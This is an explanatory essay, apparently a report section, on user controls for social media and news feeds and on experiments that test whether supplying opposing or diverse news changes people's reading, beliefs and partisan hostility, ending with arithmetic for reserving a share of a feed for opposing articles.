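| Instagram's "Your Algorithm" | Topics to add or remove | Accounts and political slant |
| Instagram's opt-out for US teenagers | Recommendations on or off | The accounts Instagram suggests following |
| Google's preferred sources | Outlets to show more often | Which of their articles appear, and what other outlets appear beside them |
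| Bluesky's custom feeds | Which feed to read | The rule inside a feed that somebody else built |
| X's "For you" and "Following" tabs | A ranked feed or a chronological one | How the ranking works |

None of these controls sets the sample size. Social media feeds have no fixed length, so users see items until they choose to stop scrolling. Readers who want a specific number of stories, such as five or fifty, have to ask a conversational assistant.

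People can also shape a feed by hiding individual comments and by muting or blocking accounts. The psychologists Talaifar, Ashokkumar and Swann note that these tools help against harassment but can also cut people off from legitimate opposing views. In the terms of Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, they are tools for selective avoidance, while a topic panel or a list of favourite outlets mostly serves selective exposure.

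### How many people change a setting

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has found that only 26% of people say they have ever used the controls that reduce sensitive content on social media. Among those who knew about the controls but didn't use them, 26% said they lacked the time, 14% found them too complex and 10% couldn't find them.

*How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 3,500 UK adults that Ofcom then ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies behavioural science to public policy. Participants signed up to an imitation social network and chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". They then browsed 24 posts, of which twelve contained hate, violence or misinformation if they had chosen all types, and two if they had chosen reduced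 content. At the end, the site asked whether they wanted to keep their setting.

When the site pre-selected neither option, 24% of people chose the reduced version, compared with 15% when it pre-selected "All content types" and 29% when it described sensitive content on the same page, without an extra click. Among people who started with no pre-selected option, 87% kept their choice after browsing.

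The researchers expected people influenced by the default to switch more often once they saw the feed, but these people did not. *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds*, the Behavioural Insights Team's commentary on the trial, suggests that most users have no strong preference about such settings and may prefer to skip a post or block an account when it bothers them. This fits the inertia that Braghieri and colleagues found in people's lists of outlets. If a news app set its slant control to "balanced" or its list to ten items by default, many readers would probably keep those settings.

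The experiment covered a single sitting, and people may care more about the politics of their news than about a general content setting. But the site showed everyone the choice twice, whereas most real settings are in a menu, where fewer people would come across them.

Other studies give a rough idea of how many people use a control:

| Control | Who had it | Share who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for sensitive content | UK users (Ofcom) | 26% had ever used them |
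| Chronological feed on X | Active US users in 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | 24% |
| Popularity slider on an unfamiliar feed | US adults, for 60 seconds (Hsu and colleagues) | 30% |
| Popularity slider on one's own Twitter feed | US Twitter users, for 60 seconds (Hsu and colleagues) | 63% |

The first three figures are similar partly by coincidence, since one measures a habit over years, another a current setting and the third one minute of browsing. The last row, which is more informative, shows that people were about twice as likely to try a slider when the feed was their own. However, the people who saw their own feeds were also regular Twitter users, and most came from a different recruitment site.

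The X users who had switched to the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a college education than those who had kept the default. They were also more likely to use X for hard news (73% compared with 68%).

### Feeling in control

A control can change how people judge a feed even if it doesn't work. In an experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and others, a slider labelled "popularity" that shuffled the posts made people about one point more satisfied on a seven-point scale. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested this again with 762 people from a random sample of US households. Participants browsed a feed of tweets on topics they had picked. Some had no control, some had a working popularity slider, some had a fake slider that displayed random portions of the feed, and some had a button that only swapped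 the top two threads.

The effect was much smaller this time, with at most about 0.13 points between any two groups on the same seven-point scale. Those who moved a slider, real or fake, were probably slightly more satisfied, because they felt more in control. The fake slider raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. People who left the slider alone were no more satisfied than people without one, and the swap button made no clear difference. A smaller follow-up, in which 123 Twitter users browsed their own feeds, also found small effects.

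Hsu and colleagues suggest that the number of posts participants could see may explain why the earlier effect was larger. Vaccaro's participants saw ten posts at a time and could see more only by moving the slider, while Hsu's could keep scrolling. Some of the satisfaction people seemed to get from setting a criterion may therefore have come from seeing more posts.

Comparing people who used the slider with people who ignored it gives weaker evidence than comparing the groups, because participants chose whether to use it. But the experiment does show that satisfaction is a poor test of a setting. Someone who asks for more perspectives and feels in control has no easy way to check what the tool has done. The control group in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which saw no chart of its articles, also believed that its selections were diverse.

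A study published in February 2026 found that offering people a choice can also make them judge what they see more harshly. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed everyone the same posts from a fictional platform but gave only half the participants the option to filter out toxic politics. Those with the option were more satisfied with the platform, but those who asked for the filter rated the posts as more hostile than similar people without the option did.

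In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only positive posts rated them as more hostile than people who saw a mixture did. The researchers suggest that having the choice may raise people's expectations, so that they notice every remaining flaw, or that people may rate posts harshly to try to train the algorithm. The follow-up result also supports an effect of contrast or expectation, since a mild post looks milder next to a nasty one.

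The first of these explanations would matter for slant settings, because readers who ask for "civil, non-partisan news" might come to see an ordinary opposing article as violating their instructions. Alqabandi and colleagues did not test this, and their main comparison depends on how well they matched people who chose the filter with people who never had the chance to.

### Settings that inherit a list

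Many controls limit a feed to accounts or outlets that a person already follows. Instagram's opt-out for teenagers does this, as does X's "Following" tab, and a reader can ask an assistant to use only their usual sources. If an algorithm influenced which sources a person follows, it still affects what they see under these settings.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, the experiment that Pisani and colleagues drew on. In summer 2023 they paid active US users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people finished. Of these, 76% had previously used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

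The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed where they were.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
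| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and current-events questions. Turning it off did not move them back to the left. Too little data is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect from turning it off, because more than 3,700 participants started on the ranked feed, three times as many as on the chronological one. Neither switch had a measurable effect on party identification or on hostility between the parties.

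Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Anyone who later turned the algorithm off would still follow those accounts.

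The explanation has gaps. The share of people who followed a conservative account was only 3.7 percentage points higher, which seems too small a difference to explain the whole change in opinions, and the evidence on feeds comes from the minority who installed a browser extension. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to new content, perhaps because they care more about control. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits but could not rule out differences in personality. The direction of the effect also depends on X's algorithm in 2023, and another platform's algorithm could shift opinions in a different direction or not at all.

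The experiment also shows that turning off an algorithm can narrow what people see. Among the political posts in Democrats' feeds, 9.3% were conservative on the ranked feed and 5.4% on the chronological one. Democrats had followed few conservatives, and the algorithm was adding some. For Republicans and independents combined, the conservative share was 54.2% on the ranked feed and 52.4% on the chronological one, so the chronological feed was slightly more balanced. The kind of content changed more than its politics. News organisations supplied 11% of the posts in ranked feeds and 27% in chronological ones, while political activists supplied 27% in ranked feeds and 22% in chronological ones.

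Mosseri raised the same change as an objection in September 2026, when he told Australian journalists that publishers and brands overwhelm a chronological feed. Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. He said that without ranking, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). On X, people who switched the algorithm off reported only slightly less engagement (0.06 standard deviations), a difference that chance could explain. The platforms and measures differ, so both findings may be right. Someone who uses a feed mainly for news may still be glad to see more from publishers.

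How much a person's list of followed accounts reflects the algorithm depends on when they opt out. Suppose a reader follows 30 accounts, six of them conservative, and then a ranked feed leads them to follow ten more over a year, seven of them conservative. The conservative share rises from a fifth to about a third (13 of 40). Switching to a chronological feed does not change that share, and the reader would have to unfollow about six conservative accounts to restore the old balance. A teenager who turns off recommendations on their first day on Instagram will build a list with much less influence from the algorithm than one who turns them off after three years.

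## Experiments in which diversity is supplied rather than chosen

A news tool can, without being asked, add articles that a reader's habits or settings would leave out, and several research teams have tested the effects. If readers who adjust their settings with a slider end up with a narrower selection than readers who get a mixture automatically, the slider needs some justification other than diversity. In Liu and colleagues' study, the viewpoint diversity of slider users fell within an hour, though it fell just as much among people without sliders.

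### Home news and world news

Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, used POPROX, a research platform that emails its US readers a daily newsletter of Associated Press stories. They randomly divided 120 readers into three groups of 40 and, for five weeks in May and June 2025, varied how the software picked each group's top ten articles.

For the comparison group, the software matched the mix of topics to the reader's past clicks. Someone whose clicks had been 20% politics and 80% sport would get about two politics stories and eight sports stories. For the second group, the software also matched the balance of domestic and world news to everything AP had published that day, whatever the reader usually clicked on. It filled the newsletter one place at a time with whichever article gave the highest value of

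0.15 × predicted interest − 0.6 × locality mismatch − 0.25 × topic mismatch

Locality mismatch compares the shares of domestic and world news in AP's output (p) with their shares in the newsletter (q). It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the two categories, which is zero when the shares are identical. If 30% of AP's stories are world news and the rest are domestic, a newsletter with one world story in ten has a mismatch of 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. With two world stories in ten, the mismatch falls to about 0.03.

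The same mismatch, calculated across all the articles each reader received, was typically 0.06 in the comparison group. Across all the articles they clicked on, it was typically 0.10. In the second group, it was about 97% lower for articles received and 93% lower for articles clicked. In the 30% example, that is like raising world news from 16% to 27% of what readers see, and from 13% to 25% of what they open. The balance of what people opened therefore changed almost as much as the balance of what they saw. Readers in the comparison group had about a 4% chance of clicking on any given article, and there was no sign that the added stories reduced clicking.

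A third group got the same selection, but a language model rewrote the headlines of some added stories to link them to the reader's interests. In a pilot, the model had linked an article about the death of Virginia Giuffre, who had accused Jeffrey Epstein of abuse, to one about a change of leadership at 7-Eleven, as two stories of "determination". The researchers then allowed links to earlier articles only when the two stories were similar enough, which was true of 10% of articles. The rewritten headlines attracted more clicks, but the group's reading was no more balanced than the second group's.

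Only 67 participants clicked on anything, and the researchers didn't measure beliefs or follow readers after the five weeks. The experiment also tested geographic rather than political diversity. A story about an election in Japan is unlikely to contradict an American reader's political views, so the reader has less reason to skip it than an article attacking their party. The result shows that people will read unfamiliar news if it appears in front of them, but not that they will read news that opposes their views.

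### A place for every political position

An earlier experiment in Switzerland did supply political diversity. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, built an app with articles from six German-language outlets and hid each article's outlet. The app gave each article a political score, the average political position of readers who spent more than ten seconds on it. In that average, readers who liked an article for its politics counted three times, and those who disliked its politics didn't count.

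Participants used the app for five weeks. The final sample had 88 people who saw the newest articles first, 35 who got articles that matched their own position, and 28 who got a politically diverse list. The diverse list included at least one article for every political orientation and slightly more from the centre.

The lists changed what people read. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average distance between a reader's position and the articles they read was 0.21 with matched lists, 0.35 with the newest articles first and 0.43 with diverse lists. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent in the app or in how useful they found the news, for example in helping them understand society. But with 28 and 35 people, a comparison of the diverse and matched lists would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a moderate loss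 of usefulness.

Readers with diverse lists agreed more with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views", especially if they were conservative. Heitz and colleagues describe the gain as smaller among liberals, but their figures imply something less comfortable. If a reader's position runs from 0 (conservative) to 1 (liberal), the estimated difference from the newest-first group, on a five-point scale, is

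difference in tolerance = 1.44 − 2.57 × position

Tolerance rose by 1.44 points for the most conservative readers and 0.16 for those in the middle, and fell by 1.13 for the most liberal. The estimates for the two ends come from very few people, but they don't support the claim that diverse lists make everyone more tolerant.

The researchers also did not measure tolerance before people started using the app or after they stopped. Of the 265 people they recruited, they kept only 151, nearly all of whom had used the app for at least three hours. Their planned split implies that about 66% of the people with matched lists stayed in the sample, compared with 53% of those with diverse lists. If less tolerant readers were more likely to give up on the diverse list, those who remained would look more tolerant even if nobody had changed.

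*Experimenting with Choice Architectures to Enhance News Diversification* (Bruns, 2024) reports on an experiment that Nicolas Mattis presented at a conference. About 700 people in the Netherlands read articles about a proposed transgender law in an experimental app and then voted on it. Varying the diversity of the coverage had very limited effects and may have made the articles seem lower in quality. Positive and negative effects may have cancelled out, and the experiment was short.

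### Offering outlets on Facebook

In early 2018, Levy ran an experiment with 37,494 American Facebook users. At the end of a survey, one group could follow up to four conservative outlets with a click, another could follow up to four liberal ones, and a control group got no offer. Levy supplied the options, but participants could refuse them and were not paid to accept. Of those offered like-minded outlets, 59% followed at least one, compared with 48% of those offered opposing outlets.

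Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds and the news sites they visited. Over two weeks, offering people opposing outlets led them to see 31 more posts from those outlets, and offering like-minded outlets led to 64 more. People in the control group saw about 2,335 posts of all kinds, so 31 posts are just over 1% of a feed. Even so, visits to the opposing outlets' websites rose from 1.7 to about 3.0 per person.

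To explain the gap between 31 and 64, Levy broke exposure into three parts:

posts seen from an outlet = whether the person follows it × its share of their feed × total posts they see

The second part, which Facebook's algorithm controls, accounted for more of the gap than the other two. Even when people followed an opposing outlet, the algorithm gave it less space than a like-minded one. Adding a source to a reader's list therefore does not guarantee that its articles will be shown.

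About two months after the offer, people offered opposing outlets were slightly less hostile towards the other party than people offered like-minded ones. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations on an index of attitudes, or 0.06 among those who accepted. The gap between how warmly people rated the two parties, on a scale from 0 to 100, shrank by about 1 point among those who accepted.

Being offered liberal or conservative outlets had no detectable effect on people's political opinions. Across 20 questions on subjects such as tariffs and the investigation into Russian interference, the two groups differed by 0.005 standard deviations. Levy suggests that people learned why the other party held its positions but did not find the reasons important enough to change their own. The largest effect was on how hard people found it to see things from the other party's point of view, which fits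 this explanation.

The effect on which news sites people visited weakened over the first six weeks but was still there after twelve. Levy measured feelings only once, so the experiment can't show whether the drop in hostility lasted.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla supplied much more opposing news in a 2020 experiment, which the *Journal of Politics* published in 2025 (PoliSciData, *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*). According to Picot's interview with the two researchers, *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little of the more liberal channels CNN and MSNBC.

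Researchers recruited 763 people who were willing to switch channels for at least an hour a week. About 40%, chosen at random, could earn $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evening for four weeks. The researchers quizzed them on the programmes to check that they were watching. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that these participants watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week, which comes to about 23 hours in total.

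Three days after the payments stopped, the paid participants' beliefs differed from the control group's on subjects that CNN had covered. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that they were 6 percentage points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Their rating of Donald Trump fell by 3 points out of 100. The experiment had no effect on how they voted in that autumn's presidential election, and their attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed.

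Participants learned from CNN, and their opinion of Fox News fell, but their opinion of CNN did not rise. In *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022), people received a week of news with a randomly assigned partisan balance. Seeing more news from the other side's outlets similarly did not make Republicans more positive about MSNBC, but it did make Democrats less likely to consider Fox News unfair.

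The effects on beliefs did not last. Lempinen reports that two months later most participants had returned almost completely to their old viewing habits and opinions. Kalla was more cautious in Yale Alumni Magazine, calling the later data inconclusive but saying that many of the effects seemed to have dissipated.

The amount of exposure probably explains part of the difference from Levy's results, since 23 hours of television is far more than 31 Facebook posts. Broockman and Kalla also asked different questions. Theirs were about particular claims that only one of the two channels had covered, and people update such beliefs more easily than their position on tariffs. Broockman and Kalla call this selective reporting *partisan coverage filtering*. For example, Fox News said little about Trump's mistakes in the pandemic, and CNN said little about his role in agreements between Israel and Arab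 states.

The experiment covered only conservatives, because Trump was president and the researchers could afford just one version. All participants had agreed to watch CNN for money, so viewers who would have refused are missing. Participants were also free to keep watching Fox, since the researchers "did not explicitly instruct" them to stop, according to a statement quoted by the fact-checking website Truth or Fiction.

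### News added to a social media feed

Neither of those experiments kept opposing news in front of people indefinitely, as a platform could. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. It used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election, with five algorithms and a control group.

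The algorithm most relevant here, "Add News", ran on the feeds of 1,444 people. It added posts from 95 credible news organisations with a range of political leanings, matched to topics that interested each user. News could make up at most 15% of the feed, and users had no control over the share.

Hostility between the parties fell by 0.044 standard deviations, close to Levy's result. But news knowledge did not increase significantly, and people reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.068 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that news is often unpleasant and that the added posts may have displaced posts people valued.

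Add News supplied everyone with a range of outlets rather than ones chosen to oppose each user's views, so the drop in hostility might come from reading more reliable news of any kind. The effect lasted through months of continuous supply, but the final survey took place while the algorithm was still running and did not measure what happened afterwards. Since Fox News viewers lost most of their gains after the payments ended, a permanent change to a feed looks more promising than a single campaign.

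### Showing readers their own balance

A tool can also show people how one-sided their reading is without choosing articles for them. Balancer, a browser extension, did this and had a small effect on left-leaning readers. Munson and colleagues found that people whose reading was already balanced hardly changed. They didn't measure attitudes, and they warn that balanced reading can sometimes make people more polarised.

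Balancer left every article where it was, so it respected readers' choices more than Add News did. But it wasn't neutral, because the researchers set the target at the middle of their own scale and users couldn't choose a different one. Munson and colleagues discuss taking such a goal from the user, from other people's behaviour, or from the designer.

Readers may be more committed to a goal they set themselves, but they can set it at any level they like. Comparing readers with their peers can backfire. In research on household energy use, people who learned that they used less than their neighbours tended to increase their use, unless the message also praised them. A news reader who learned that opposing articles make up 10% of what most people read might likewise ease off after reaching 20%.

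The timing of feedback also matters. Balancer gave readers feedback on their past reading, and such feedback can reveal a habit but comes too late to affect the choice of a particular article. Munson and colleagues expect that information shown before a reader chooses, such as a label beside each headline, would work better. A tool could combine the two by telling readers that nearly all the articles they read last week came from one side and then pointing out today's articles from the other.

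### Who should decide

The argument for letting readers decide starts from autonomy. Adults are entitled to choose what they read, and overriding their instructions treats them as people to be managed. It also requires them to place a good deal of trust in the designer. Participants in the Swiss experiment did not notice that some lists were more diverse than others, so a designer could steer readers without their knowledge. Readers who later discovered the steering might reasonably stop believing any information the app gave about its selections.

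Readers can also ask who has the authority to define balance. Bernstein and colleagues, who want news recommenders to promote diversity, accept that the right kind of diversity depends on one's theory of democracy and on a publisher's mission. Heitz and colleagues placed slightly more articles at the centre so that everyone would read some of the same material. Someone who thinks minority opinions get too little attention would have done the opposite. Any minimum built into a tool therefore reflects somebody's political theory.

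Supporters of a minimum can answer that designers also shape a tool without one, by picking the pool of articles, the default settings and the ranking formula, and that most people keep the defaults. Without a minimum, a formula that predicts clicks, rather than the reader, often determines which articles appear. The minimum also need not be secret, because a tool can label the articles it adds and explain why they are there.

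Bernstein and colleagues argue that democracies need informed citizens and a place where competing ideas can meet, and that recommenders have taken over part of an editor's job. Heitz and colleagues add the economic argument that diverse reading has *externalities*, meaning effects on people other than the reader. Someone who reads an irritating article from the other side bears all the irritation, while everyone benefits if voters are better informed and more tolerant. People will therefore choose less diversity than would be best for society, even if they set their sliders honestly and know exactly what they want.

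Partisan coverage filtering strengthens this case, because readers can't ask for a story they don't know exists. A Fox News viewer who had never heard that infection rates were lower in other countries had no reason to request an article about it. Readers who use written instructions and sliders in AI news tools face the same limit.

Supporters of user autonomy reply that the benefits so far are small and the drawbacks fall on identifiable people. Add News slightly reduced hostility but made people's experience slightly worse, and because the two effects are on different scales, they can't be compared directly to determine whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. People can also leave a platform. In Levy's experiment, those offered opposing outlets seemed to use Facebook less, although that evidence is weak. In Jo's South Korean study, app users held more extreme views after getting articles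 from random outlets than after choosing their own.

Whether people accept the added articles voluntarily may matter. Levy contrasts the small drop in hostility among Facebook users with an experiment by Christopher Bail and others, who paid Twitter users to follow accounts that shared opposing views and found that some became more polarised. Levy's participants could ignore the offer or unfollow an outlet at any time, so people who would have reacted angrily could avoid the articles. But Broockman and Kalla also paid their participants and found no such backlash, so payment alone can't explain the difference. Bail's participants saw posts from politicians and other opinion leaders, which may provoke people more than news reports do.

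The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook users wanted less partisan lists of outlets than they had, so many readers might agree to a minimum if asked. Bernstein and colleagues want regulators to support research and help several kinds of recommender coexist, rather than extend broadcasting rules to news recommenders. Readers could then choose between tools with different minimums, though those who most dislike opposing articles would probably choose the tool with none.

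### A reserved share

A mixed design gives readers control over most of the selection and reserves the rest for articles their criteria can't remove. If r is the reserved share, all of it for opposing articles, and q is the opposing share of the places the reader controls, then

opposing share of the whole selection = r + (1 − r) × q

Suppose that r is 15%, the largest share of news that Add News put into a feed, and that 40% of the pool opposes the reader's politics. The table applies these values to three criteria from the earlier arithmetic. Its last column assumes that the reader opens opposing articles half as often as like-minded ones.

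| Effect of the reader's criterion on opposing articles | Opposing share, nothing reserved | Opposing share, 15% reserved | Opposing share of what the reader opens, 15% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 49% | 32% |
| Ten times less likely | 6% | 20% | 11% |
| Excluded | 0% | 15% | 8% |

The reserve makes the most difference to readers with the strictest criteria. For readers with no criteria, it adds opposing articles they don't need and brings the opposing share closer to half. A *floor* avoids this by adding opposing articles only if they make up less than 15% of the reader's selection. The three rows would have opposing shares of 40%, 15% and 15%, and a reader who had already asked for variety would see no change.

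The sample size complicates both versions. A reserve of 15% is three places in a list of twenty but only three quarters of a place in a list of five. If the software rounds down, a reader can escape the rule by asking for five items, and if it rounds up, the reserve becomes 20%. On a five-point political scale, the Swiss rule of at least one article for each orientation would fill a list of five and leave the reader no control.

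Reserving one place in a five-item list for an opposing article also prevents readers from getting rid of all opposing articles by repeatedly refreshing the list, as they could if it were drawn at random. They could still refresh until the opposing article was a mild one.

The position of the reserved articles also matters because POPROX readers were much less likely to click on stories further down the newsletter. Three opposing articles at the bottom of a list of twenty would satisfy the rule, but few readers would click on them. Software could instead spread them through the list, or add them to the twenty the reader requested so that they don't displace any agreeable articles. If added, the opposing articles would make up 3 of 23 items, or 13%.

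Readers could also keep some control over the reserved places. An app might let a conservative reader choose which liberal newspapers fill them, and use the same ones each week so the reader learns how they lean. If Jo is right that familiarity helps people allow for an outlet's bias, this should work better than showing a different unfamiliar source every day.

None of these experiments combined a reserved share with criteria that readers set themselves. Users of Add News could not adjust the rest of their feed through the extension, and the Swiss readers had no settings. It is therefore unclear whether people would be more willing to accept a reserved 15% if they controlled the other 85%, or would respond by making their own criteria stricter.

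Designers would also have to decide whether readers can turn the reserve off. If they can, it is only a default, though most people would probably keep it, as most kept the pre-selected settings in Ofcom's trial. Those who turned it off would include many of the readers with the strictest criteria, for whom the reserve makes the most difference.
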